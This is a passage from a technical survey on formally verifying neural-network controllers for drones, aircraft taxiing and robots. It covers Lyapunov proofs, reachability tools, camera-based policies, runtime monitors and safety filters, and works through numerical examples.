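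### The number of states

The eight-state robot arm is the largest system with a full proof in these studies, and its proof took most of a night. The quadcopter model described at the beginning has sixteen states. If a verifier had to divide each state's range into only ten parts, eight states would require a hundred million boxes and sixteen would require ten quadrillion. At a million boxes per second, checking the sixteen-state system would take more than 300 years.

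Actual verifiers do much better than this because they can accept large boxes where V falls steeply and split only where the margin is small. Better bounds also help a lot. dReal could not finish verifying the six-state quadrotor in six hours, while the Lipschitz method took eight minutes. But these improvements only slow the growth. *Hyperlyve* notes that complete branch and bound often takes too much computation to be practical for complex, higher-dimensional systems. Wei and colleagues call very large systems a fundamental challenge and suggest reducing the number of states or dividing a system into parts that can be verified separately.

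A designer can also reduce the amount of checking by settling for a weaker guarantee. A smaller region around hover needs fewer boxes, and proving that motions stay within a level set requires checking only a thin band around its edge. For the full twelve-state quadrotor, Li, Zhong and colleagues had to rely on simulated motions, which cannot rule out a small hole in the region of attraction.

### Close to the target

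Near the target, V and its rate of change both approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds can be too loose to show that V falls. For example, in the range where the two-neuron network's command is proportional to the error, the interval method accepts a piece from a to b only if b is less than 1.147a. The pieces must therefore get shorter towards zero, and no piece that contains zero can pass.

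The usual remedy is to skip a small ball around the target, but this weakens the result. In the worn loop from the section on faults, the gain was too low for small errors, so the state settled about 0.13 from the target. A verifier that skipped all errors below 0.15 would accept V = x² for that loop. The proof would show that the state gets within 0.15 of the target and stays there, but the loop is not asymptotically stable.

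Lu and colleagues found worse cases, including a function that passed an earlier method's verifier without being a Lyapunov function. Training had led it to violate the Lyapunov conditions inside the ball that the verifier skipped. Li, Zhong and colleagues found a related mistake in two earlier methods, which did not ensure that the policy outputs the right command at the target. The target was then not an equilibrium, so the claim that the system converges to it was unsound.

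There are several ways to repair this. Li, Zhong and colleagues fix the policy's output at the target by construction and skip a level set of V instead of a rectangle. They then prove that every motion enters this set in finite time and cannot leave. This is sufficient for many machines if the set is small enough.

Hu and colleagues extend the certificate to cover convergence inside the ball. They linearise the loop at the target, check its eigenvalues, and construct a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part. A limit on the curvature of the true equations then gives a radius within which this function is also valid for the nonlinear loop. For the magnetic levitation system, the method allowed a skipped ball of radius up to 0.062 in scaled units, and the actual radius was 0.04. However, they estimated the curvature limit from densely sampled states. Higher curvature between the samples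 would invalidate that step, so this part of the certificate is not yet a formal proof. A verifier could in principle bound the curvature rigorously, much as the Lipschitz method does for V.

### Measurements instead of the true state

Nearly all these proofs also assume that the policy receives the exact state, but a real drone supplies only an estimate.

If the estimation error has a known bound, a proof can include it as another disturbance. Suppose the two-neuron network receives x with an error of up to 0.02. The region of attraction still extends to 0.5, because the command is at its limit there with or without the error. Closer to the target, the error changes the command by up to 0.0075, so the state is guaranteed to settle only to within about 0.04 of it.

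The proof can instead include the estimator's equations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli cite a 2024 method for such output-feedback controllers, which act on measurements without direct access to the state. The estimator's internal variables then count as additional states, so a six-state plant with an estimate of every state becomes a twelve-state problem. Neither approach is enough for a policy that acts directly on camera images, because the proof would also need a model of how each state produces an image.

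## Reachability analysis and policies that act on raw sensor data

A Lyapunov proof covers all future time, and the largest one described above took most of a night for a system with eight states. Reachability analysis covers only the next few seconds. It computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach in that time and checks that none of those states is forbidden. Tools can now do this for a twelve-state quadrotor model, and most of the proofs about camera-fed controllers described below use the same method.

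### Enclosing every motion

Let x′ = f(x, u) be the state one control step later, and let R₀ be the set of starting states. A reachability tool computes sets R₁, R₂ and so on, such that

R_{k+1} contains f(x, π(x)) for every x in R_k.

Each R_k then contains every state the loop can be in after k steps. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools over-approximate them by enclosing them in simpler, slightly larger sets such as boxes. The enclosures include every unsafe state the loop can reach, but they can also include states it never reaches. If an enclosure touches the forbidden region, the result is therefore inconclusive unless a simulation finds a real motion that goes there.

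The scalar plant x′ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.376x shows how enclosures grow. Suppose the state starts between −0.1 and 0.1. A simple tool bounds the command u within ±0.0376 and 1.2x within ±0.12, then adds the two bounds to get ±0.158. The loop actually multiplies x by 0.824, so the true range is ±0.0824. The tool's bound is too wide because it combines the state x = 0.1 with the command for x = −0.1, and the same error recurs at every step.

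| Steps | True range | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
| 1 | ±0.082 | ±0.158 |
| 2 | ±0.068 | ±0.248 |
| 10 | ±0.014 | ±9.5 |

If states beyond 0.5 are forbidden, the analysis becomes inconclusive at the fourth step, even though every trajectory converges to zero. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this loss of precision one-step error. They reduce it by analysing the network and the plant as a single function, which in this example gives x′ = 0.824x and no error.

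A second loss, multi-step error, comes from simplifying the set after each step. Suppose the tool rounds every set outwards to whole cells 0.05 wide. The range ±0.082 touches every cell out to 0.1, so the tool rounds it back to ±0.1, and the enclosure never shrinks. Cai and colleagues address this by unrolling the loop, which means analysing several steps as one large network before rounding. Four steps together give ±0.046, which rounds to ±0.05. But each extra step adds another copy of the network, so the calculation soon requires too much computation.

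### Finite time and stability

A loop can pass a finite-time check and still be unstable. The optimal policy for γ = 0.6 multiplies errors by 1.158 at each step. If the state starts within ±0.01, it is still within ±0.19 after 20 steps. A tool would therefore correctly prove that the state stays within ±0.2 for those 20 steps, even though it can leave that range on the next one.

The result holds for all time if some later set R_N lies entirely inside R₀, because the same N steps can then repeat forever and the state never leaves the sets already computed. This proves that the motion stays bounded, but not that it settles at the target.

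### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. The table gives computing times for three of the tools on some of the problems.

| Problem | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
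|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 14 min |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
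| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | smaller start set only | not proved | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The quadrotor result is impressive next to the Lyapunov proofs. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 units, the same size as the Delft racing policies, and CORA completed the proof in only half a minute. Reachability takes less computation here because the tool follows one bundle of motions and ignores the rest of the state space. The bundle is also narrow, since positions and velocities start anywhere within ±0.4 but all the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The network commands thrust and torques, so the model leaves out the motors. JuliaReach completed a proof only when the start set was a hundredth as wide in each direction.

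A system with few states can still be hard to verify if the proof must cover many control steps. The cart-pole has only four states, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA's proof for the cart-pole covers only 40% of the start set's width in each dimension, or under 3% of its volume. The *MonoRace* network issues 500 commands a second, so five seconds would take 2,500 steps.

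Sasaki and colleagues blame the docking failure on the safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance, but the growth of CORA's enclosure over 40 steps seems at least as likely a cause. The enclosure blew up while the simulated motions looked stable, and JuliaReach proved the same condition in about seven seconds once the range of starting speeds was halved.

In the navigation problem, training greatly affected how quickly a network could be verified. Two networks had the same architecture, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with weight updates computed from whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. Whether a controller meets a requirement can also depend on the timing of its commands. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as reacting continuously. Under that assumption, a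 single-pendulum controller fails a requirement that the other tools proved for commands held constant between updates.

Progress on these problems has slowed. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same proofs and failures as in 2025, with some faster times. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or takes more than 12 inputs.

### No formula for the camera

All of these networks receive the state. A policy that receives camera images or lidar scans acts on an observation o instead:

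x′ = f(x, π(o)), o = h(x, ξ).

Here ξ is everything else that affects the sensor, such as lighting, weather and marks on the ground. Nobody can write down h for a real scene, or the closed loop that depends on it. A phrase like "all images of a car five metres ahead" has no mathematical definition that a verifier could use.

Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a hand-written controller turns the estimates into a steering angle. The system is therefore not end-to-end, but its camera input poses the same difficulty as an end-to-end policy's. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was to stay within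 1.5 metres of the centreline, and tests this in 30-second simulations.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that verifying a network's robustness on individual images does not show how it will behave over many steps, where each steering error changes the next image. A proof about the whole loop needs a substitute for h.

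### Using the geometry of the scene

In simple scenes, an engineer can derive h. In an ideal camera, a point Y metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance F·Y/Z from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length. If the scene consists only of painted lines at known positions, this formula determines the whole image, and the analysis can treat the camera as a known part of the plant.

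The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the scene contains nothing else. This is the easiest assumption to test, since an engineer can survey the runway and calibrate the camera, but it is also easy to violate, for example with a shadow or a skid mark. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that bounds based on geometry work well for runway landing and lane keeping but struggle in unstructured surroundings.

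### A generative network in place of the camera

Another option is to train a second network to imitate the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small version of the taxiing network that takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels:

1. They collected 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading.
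2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The generator receives the position, the heading and two extra numbers, called latent variables, that represent all other variation.
3. They joined the generator to the taxiing network. The combined network takes four numbers and outputs estimates for steering, so a verifier can bound it.
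4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline, from most starting states with a reasonably small heading error. From headings within 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the result holds for all later times. Cai and colleagues later tightened the enclosure with their two remedies, giving a final set of 240 cells, compared with 661 for the original method.

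These proofs assume that the generator can produce every image the camera will deliver. Katz and colleagues tested this by finding the closest generated image to each training image. Most were close, but hardly any can match exactly, and a small difference in pixels could still change the network's output. The test also doesn't cover conditions missing from the training images, such as rain, dusk or another runway. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the latent variables after seeing flawed images at its edges. This makes the proof easier but reduces the set of images it covers, although they report little effect on how closely the generated images match the training images.

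Emergency braking is a harder test. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance to a stopped car. The state space is divided into 10,000 cells, and the controller sets the braking 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they rounded the reachable set out to whole cells after every step. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 1.5 centimetres in one step, but some states still cross into the next cell, and all 60 centimetres of that cell then count as reachable. Repeated rounding eventually extends the reachable set to the stopped car. Unrolling three steps before rounding solved part of the problem.

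Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) resolved the remaining cells in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. For many of them, they worked backward from collisions to compute the states that could still lead to one, then showed that the forward enclosure contains none of those states. They also verified most of a version with colour images.

| Study | Images | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
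|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Greyscale | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because the car physically cannot stop in time. With the braking constants that Akinwande and colleagues give, a car at speed v needs at least v²/15.9 metres to stop, and about 32% of the grid is closer than that. The computing time is a greater concern, at over a thousand hours on a high-end graphics card for only two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Cai and colleagues also found that a controller is easier to verify when it issues commands less often. At 5 commands a second instead of 20, the unresolved share fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the car braked slightly worse, so choosing the control rate by how much a tool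 can prove would favour the worse controller.

Researchers disagree about whether the image model should include latent variables. Geng and colleagues leave them out because a latent with no physical meaning forces the verifier to consider images that no camera would produce. Their model gives one image per state. With a GAN in its place, the enclosures were between 2 and 637 times larger. Akinwande and colleagues object that a model without latents has no variation to bound, so the proof covers only one set of conditions. They tie each latent to a physical quantity such as lighting, which at least lets an engineer say which conditions the proof covers. For taxiing, their image model also reproduced unseen frames somewhat better than the GAN did. But they trained and tested it on simulated frames, and they say that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

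### Bounding the perception error

A simpler approach treats the camera and perception network as one sensor with bounded error. If the sensor's state estimate is always within e of the true state, a proof can include the error as a disturbance, as in the Lyapunov examples.

For taxiing, the steering law in the study by Katz and colleagues is

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

with the estimated position p̂ in metres and the angles in degrees. If the estimates are wrong by constant amounts e_p and e_θ, the aircraft settles where φ = 0, at

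p = −e_p − 0.59e_θ.

A constant error of 1 metre and 5 degrees can therefore keep it as far as 4 metres from the centreline. This would satisfy a 10-metre limit but not Boeing's requirement of 1.5 metres.

This assumes that no image in service ever produces a larger error. Tests can refute this but can't prove it, because they measure errors only on the images tested. Average accuracy doesn't help much either. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports average errors of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees for Boeing's full-size network, and the largest errors must be bigger than these averages.

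### Treating perception as chance

Păsăreanu and colleagues model how often the network is wrong. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then counted how the network classified 11,108 images. It was right about position in 62% and about heading in 70%. It classified an aircraft pointing straight ahead as pointing left 30% of the time. In the analysis, these frequencies replace both the camera and the network, so the size of the images no longer matters. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps.

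The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. When Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the frequencies, they could complete it for only four steps within a two-hour limit. They also treated misreadings that never occurred in the sample as impossible.

They explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the sample consists of independent draws from it. An engineer can check the first assumption by comparing images from service with the sample, but only for conditions that have already occurred. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how badly this assumption can fail. In bright conditions, TaxiNet classified 964 images of a centred, straight aircraft correctly and mistook 44 for one particular heading error. In dark conditions, it classified 499 correctly and mistook 621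 for the same error.

The model also draws a new error at every step, whereas real errors are likely to persist because successive images look alike. If the 30% misreading occurred independently at each step, five in a row would happen about once in 400 attempts. If lasting glare caused it, five in a row could happen nearly a third of the time. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires recorded sequences of images rather than a collection of separate ones.

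### When there is no perception stage

Error bounds and misreading frequencies both measure how an estimate of the state differs from the true state. A policy that goes directly from pixels to motor commands produces no such estimate, so neither applies. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls for new ways to certify systems that intertwine perception and control in this way.

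One substitute is to bound the error in the controller's command, which is more relevant than the difference in pixels. Geng and colleagues verified controllers that map 96-by-96-pixel images directly to actions, and they trained their image model so that the controller would respond to generated images as it does to real ones. Over 20 steps, the motions with real and generated images differed by an average of 0.07% to 0.8% of the state's range on three tasks, and by 4.5% on a braking task. A proof about the real control loop would need a limit on the largest difference, but these figures are averages from 20 starting states.

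An image can also leave out part of the state. A single frame shows where a mass is but not how fast it is moving. Suppose a policy pushes a frictionless mass along a line using only its position z, so that

z̈ = −k(z).

If the only force on a unit mass is −k(z), set by a policy that observes only the position z, the quantity ½ż² + ∫k(z)dz stays constant whatever function k training produces. The mass therefore can't come to rest at the target unless it starts there, so no such policy is asymptotically stable.

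Designers usually give the policy a memory so that it can infer the speed, but the proof then has to cover the memory too. If the policy stores its previous image, a tool that replaces the camera with a model can track the earlier state instead of the pixels, but this still doubles the number of dimensions.

The CartPole controller that Geng and colleagues verified has no memory, and its camera shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not how fast either is changing. They checked whether the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and for about 92% of the set of starting states they proved either that it does or that it doesn't. The same controller cannot be proved stable. Because its force depends only on position and angle, any motion of a frictionless cart-pole also obeys the equations when run backwards, so for every motion that approaches rest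 there is another that moves away from it.

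## Guarantees built into the controller's structure

The proofs in the last two sections apply to finished networks. A retrained network needs a new proof, which may fail. A designer can instead establish the guarantee before training by restricting the weights, placing the network inside a controller known to be stable, or adding a monitor that can override its output. If training then goes badly, the controller performs poorly but the guarantee still holds, provided the plant meets the design's assumptions, which a worn actuator can violate.

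### Projecting the weights after each training step

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) trains networks that must keep a stated disk margin, which allows for simultaneous changes in the loop's gain and phase. A loop with large separate gain and phase margins may still become unstable after a tiny change in both together.

In the symmetric version, a loop has disk margin α if it stays stable when any factor of the form

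f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α,

multiplies the command. Here δ is a complex number, so the size of f represents a change in gain and its angle a shift in phase. Real values of δ give the range of gains that the loop tolerates:

(2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α).

Junnarkar's group chose α = 0.353, which allows gains from 0.70 to 1.43 (about 3 dB) and phase shifts of up to 20°. An actuator could lose 30% of its strength without the guarantee failing. Their version also covers changes over time, such as a motor that weakens during a flight. These margins are about half the usual criteria of 6 dB and 45°. Guaranteeing both would take an α of about 0.83.

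To check a network, the method separates it into a linear part and its activation functions. The output of a tanh or ReLU unit always lies between zero and its input, and the proof uses only this fact about the units. The disk margin holds if a certain matrix inequality has a solution, part of which is a quadratic Lyapunov function. A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably, can search for one. Training then repeats these steps:

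1. Take one reinforcement-learning step, which gives new weights θ′.
2. Search for a certificate that θ′ has the disk margin. If one exists, keep θ′ and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, solve a second semidefinite program to find a nearby controller that has the margin, together with its certificate.
4. Hold that certificate fixed, find the weights closest to θ′ that satisfy it, and continue training from those.

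Steps 3 and 4 are the projection. On the scalar plant x′ = 1.2x + u, the loop converges if the network's effective gain, −π(x)/x, lies between 0.2 and 2.2 at every state. To tolerate changes in gain alone, by factors from 0.70 to 1.43, the effective gain must lie between 0.286 and 1.54. If a training step lowered it to 0.25 at some state, the projection would raise it back to 0.286.

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a flexible rod standing on a cart, with three training runs per controller. Out of a maximum reward of 4,000, two kinds of unconstrained network reached about 3,000, the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500. Part of the gap between the unconstrained and guaranteed networks may come from a loose proof rather than from robustness itself, because the proof has to hold for every activation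 function whose output lies between zero and its input.

The certificate also applies to a simpler plant than the simulated one. It assumes a rigid rod and unlimited force, whereas the simulated rod bends and the force is limited to 20 newtons. The margin is meant to cover such differences, but the certificate does not show that 3 dB and 20° are enough for these two.

Projection can also guarantee much less than stability. The 2026 paper *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* concerns networks whose output is the solution of an equation. After every update, a projection that takes little compute keeps the weights small enough that the equation always has exactly one solution. The controller then always produces a definite command, but the command may still destabilise the plant.

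### A learned term driven by prediction errors

Another design adds a learned term to a classical controller in such a way that the learned term cannot form a feedback loop. Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, use it for fast quadcopter flight. At each step, a model Ĝ of the drone predicts the current state from the previous state and command. The network Q receives the prediction error and a reference path, and its output is added to that of the classical controller k:

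x̂(t) = Ĝ(x(t−1), u(t−1)),

u(t) = k(x(t)) + Q(x(t) − x̂(t)).

If the model is exact, the prediction error consists only of outside disturbances, such as gusts. The drone's own commands don't affect it, so Q's output doesn't feed back into its input. Q is a recurrent equilibrium network, which is contracting for any weights: two copies given the same inputs converge from any starting states. Q's output therefore stays bounded when the disturbances are bounded, and the classical loop remains stable under a bounded input.

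Pries and Ryll call the resulting guarantee "universal", and it does cover every possible set of weights. But it assumes an exact model, disturbances that do not depend on the state, and a classical controller that already makes the loop contracting. Pries and Ryll point out that a model error makes the prediction error depend on the commands. This closes a feedback loop through Q, which can destabilise the drone unless Q's sensitivity to its input is suitably limited.

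A worn actuator causes this kind of model error. On the scalar plant, let the classical part be −0.376x and let the learned part multiply the prediction error by −q. With a new actuator, the error in x shrinks by the same factor for every q. If the actuator delivers only a fraction η of each command, the model mispredicts the next state by (1 − η)u, and the learned part reacts to its own earlier command. The stability limits then vary greatly with q.

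| Learned gain q | Error factor, new actuator | Actuator may weaken to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learned part) | 0.824 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.824 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.824 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 83% |

With q = 1, the learned part cancels a steady disturbance and makes the loop far more tolerant of wear than the classical controller alone. With q = 5, it makes the loop much less tolerant. The guarantee for the exact model holds for both values, so how much wear the loop tolerates depends on training unless the designer also limits q.

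In simulation, adding the learned term reduced crashes. When the drone was 30% heavier than its model, none of 30 test flights crashed, compared with 7% for the classical controller alone and 10% for a nonlinear predictive controller. The theorem assumes an exact model, so it does not cover this case, and the evidence is experimental. With an outside force of 15 newtons, about twice the drone's weight, the crash rates were 3% (one flight), 7% and 27%, respectively. Motor limits are a likely cause, since no classical controller can keep the loop contracting once the motors have no thrust to spare.

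Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, study the same structure more generally. They show that ordinary gradient training can search over all its weights while every candidate keeps the loop stable. Their examples include short training horizons and rewards that do nothing to encourage stability, either of which can otherwise allow a high-scoring policy to leave the loop unstable. They also show that if the designer wants neighbouring motions to converge as well, outside disturbances can destroy that convergence when the plant is nonlinear and the controller receives only partial measurements. A drone that estimates its state from a camera meets both conditions.

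### Treating the network as a bounded disturbance

A robust classical controller can also tolerate a learned term that does form a feedback loop, provided the term is small enough. To reduce the variation between training runs, Cheng and colleagues mix the two commands with a fixed weight λ:

u = (u_learned + λ·u_prior) / (1 + λ).

Here u_prior comes from a conventional controller, called the control prior. Mixing provably multiplies the variance that noisy gradient estimates cause in the policy by 1/(1 + λ)². With λ = 4, the learned command has a fifth of the weight, and this variance falls to 4% of its value without mixing. But the mixed policy may stay closer to the prior than the best policy would.

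Some of that reduction is arithmetic, because anything that carries a fifth of the weight varies less, but arithmetic alone doesn't explain the rewards. On a simulated cart-pole, Cheng's group designed the prior from a model with errors of about 60% in mass and length, and trained with six seeds for each value of λ. Values around 4 gave higher rewards than learning alone, with less spread. Larger values reduced the spread further but lowered the reward. Results still varied widely when the network first learned to imitate the prior and then trained without it. The same pattern appeared in a car-following task based on recorded traffic.

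If the prior is robust, the mixed loop also has a stability guarantee throughout training. The proof treats the difference between the learned command and the prior as a bounded disturbance and shows that the state ends up in a region around the target. For example, suppose the prior on the scalar plant is −0.376x and the learned command differs from it by at most 0.1. With λ = 4, the network can push the state by at most 0.02 per step, so the state settles to within 0.11 of the target. At 70% actuator strength, this distance doubles to 0.22, and below 53% the guarantee no longer holds.

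Ryu and Choi (2024), in *CNN-based End-to-End Adaptive Controller with Stability Guarantees*, go further and prove that the tracking error converges to zero while the network is still learning. Their controller uses a convolutional network of the kind common in image processing. Its "image" is a table of the last ten errors, states and commands, though in principle it could be a camera picture. The network starts from random weights and adjusts them continuously during operation. The command is

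u = −Φ − k_s·sgn(e),

where Φ is the network's output, e the tracking error, and sgn(e) is +1 or −1 according to the error's sign. The second term always pushes towards the target at full strength k_s, however small the error.

The proof relies heavily on this switching term. The learning rule keeps the weights within a fixed bound, which limits how wrong the network can be, and the error converges if k_s is large enough to overcome the network's remaining inaccuracy. The required k_s depends on how well the best possible network could fit the unknown plant, so a designer has to guess it. A high guess is safe in theory, but a command that flips between two extremes around the target is hard on real actuators.

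The theorem also covers few real machines. It requires a plant of the form ẋ = f(x) + u, with a separate, fully effective command for every state variable. A mass on a line falls outside this form, because a force changes its speed directly but its position only indirectly. So does the quadcopter model described earlier, which has sixteen states but only four motors. Ryu and Choi tested the controller on a two-state simulation, where it recovered after a large force suddenly appeared. They did not test it with a weakened actuator, which would reduce the switching term to η·k_s and violate the theorem's assumption that commands take full effect.

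### A backup controller and a switching rule

Runtime assurance leaves the network unconstrained and adds a trusted component that can override it. In the Simplex architecture, that component consists of a simple, verified backup controller and a monitor that switches control between the network and the backup. A second copy of the network would be a poor backup because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, learned components tend to share faults.

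Let B be a set of states from which the backup converges without entering a forbidden state. At each step:

1. The network proposes a command u.
2. The monitor predicts the next state, x′ = f(x, u).
3. If x′ lies in B, the machine carries out u. Otherwise, it carries out the backup's command.

A machine that starts in B then stays in B whatever the network proposes, because the backup also keeps it there.

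The monitor has to check that the next state will be inside B, the backup's own region of attraction, because by the time the machine nears a forbidden state the backup may be unable to save it. For example, suppose the backup is the two-neuron controller from the section on Lyapunov proofs, which commands at most ±0.1 and recovers from errors below 0.5. If errors of 1 or more are forbidden, a monitor that waited until the error reached 0.9 would switch to the backup too late, since the next two errors would be 0.98 and 1.08. A monitor that checks for B intervenes much earlier. If the error is 0.45 and the network proposes no command, the next error would be 0.54, which is outside B, so the backup takes over and brings the error to 0.44.

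Engineers can rarely compute B exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. The smaller this set, the more often the monitor interrupts a network that was doing nothing dangerous. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this set for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Before deployment, they compute a separate region for each range of path curvature. During operation, the monitor intersects only the regions for the curvatures just ahead. It also has several backups and accepts a command if any of them could recover.

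In Jäger and colleagues' design, the monitor returns control only once the state is well inside a smaller ellipsoid around the target. If it returned control as soon as the state was back inside B, the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the edge. The robot stayed safe under injected faults, and the monitor also protected a network trained by imitation on the physical robot. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. That is fast enough for the robot, but the worst case would be too slow for the *MonoRace* network, which issues a command every 2 milliseconds.

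This guarantee covers only safety. A network that always pushed the machine outwards would send it back and forth between the edge of B and the centre forever, which is safe but not asymptotically stable. To make the machine settle, someone has to leave the backup controller running it.

Actuator wear shrinks B but doesn't change the monitor. At 70% actuator strength, the two-neuron backup's region shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35, so a monitor that still used 0.5 could intervene too late. The designer can use 0.35 from the start, but the monitor would then interrupt more often while the machine is new. A possible compromise is to adapt the delivery robot's method by including actuator strength as a parameter alongside curvature, so that the monitor uses the region that matches the current wear. This would require a trustworthy estimate of that wear, and the guarantee wouldn't cover actuators weaker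 than the weakest one considered in the design.

### Filtering the command

A safety filter corrects the network's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside the permitted set and zero on its edge. The filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one for which

dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive constant. Well inside the set, this allows h to fall quickly. At the edge, h may no longer fall at all, so the state cannot leave. For many machines, finding the command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every step.

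Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, show what such a filter can do to stability margins. Their example has a position-like state x₁ and its rate x₂:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = 25x₁ + 2x₂ + 20u.

The controller alone has a gain margin of 8.14 dB and a phase margin of 47°. The filter must keep x₂ between −30 and 30. While the filter is active at the upper limit, it sets u so that ẋ₂ = 15(30 − x₂). This equation does not contain x₁, so feedback no longer drives x₁ towards its target. One eigenvalue is zero, and both margins fall to zero.

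All the simulated motions still respected the limit and reached the target, so a temporary loss of margin need not be harmful. However, margins measured without the filter do not apply while the filter is working. Autenrieb and colleagues propose filtering the pilot's or planner's reference signal instead, which leaves the inner controller unchanged. They give a condition under which the linearised loop keeps a required rate of decay. Their method needs an explicit model of the closed loop, including the controller, which designers have for a conventional autopilot but rarely for an end-to-end network.

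A more basic problem is that the safety condition and the actuator limits can conflict, leaving no acceptable command, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. On the scalar plant with commands limited to ±0.1, a filter that had to keep the error below 0.8 would work at 0.7 and again at 0.74, but at 0.79 even a full command would lead to an error of about 0.85. The permitted set therefore has to stay within ±0.5, the same region that the Simplex monitor needed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) adds that software must distinguish this case, where no safe command exists, from a numerical failure, where the solver may have missed one.

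A worn actuator makes the filter's predictions wrong. If the actuator has only 70% of its normal strength, a command that should reduce the next error by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.07. Starting from an error of 0.45, the filter would predict a next error of 0.44, but the actual error would be 0.47 and would keep growing. The filter gives no warning unless someone compares its predictions with the actual errors.

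### A table of the network's mistakes

If a trusted reference already exists for every relevant input, engineers can record where the network disagrees with it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two experimental systems that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. The reference is a table of the best advice for each situation. The table is too big for aircraft computers, so a set of small networks replaces it.

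After training, the group at the German Aerospace Center compared the networks with the reference at every grid point. The system that advises pilots to climb or descend has over 36 million of these points. The group stored each disagreement in a smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if there is no entry.

| System | Network agrees with reference | Networks | Safety net | Total |
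|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left or right | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB |
| Climb or descend | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the reference at every grid point, however badly training went. A worse network only needs a larger safety net. Of these designs, this one separates the guarantee from training most cleanly, and Christensen and colleagues argue that it suits regulators' demands for verification.

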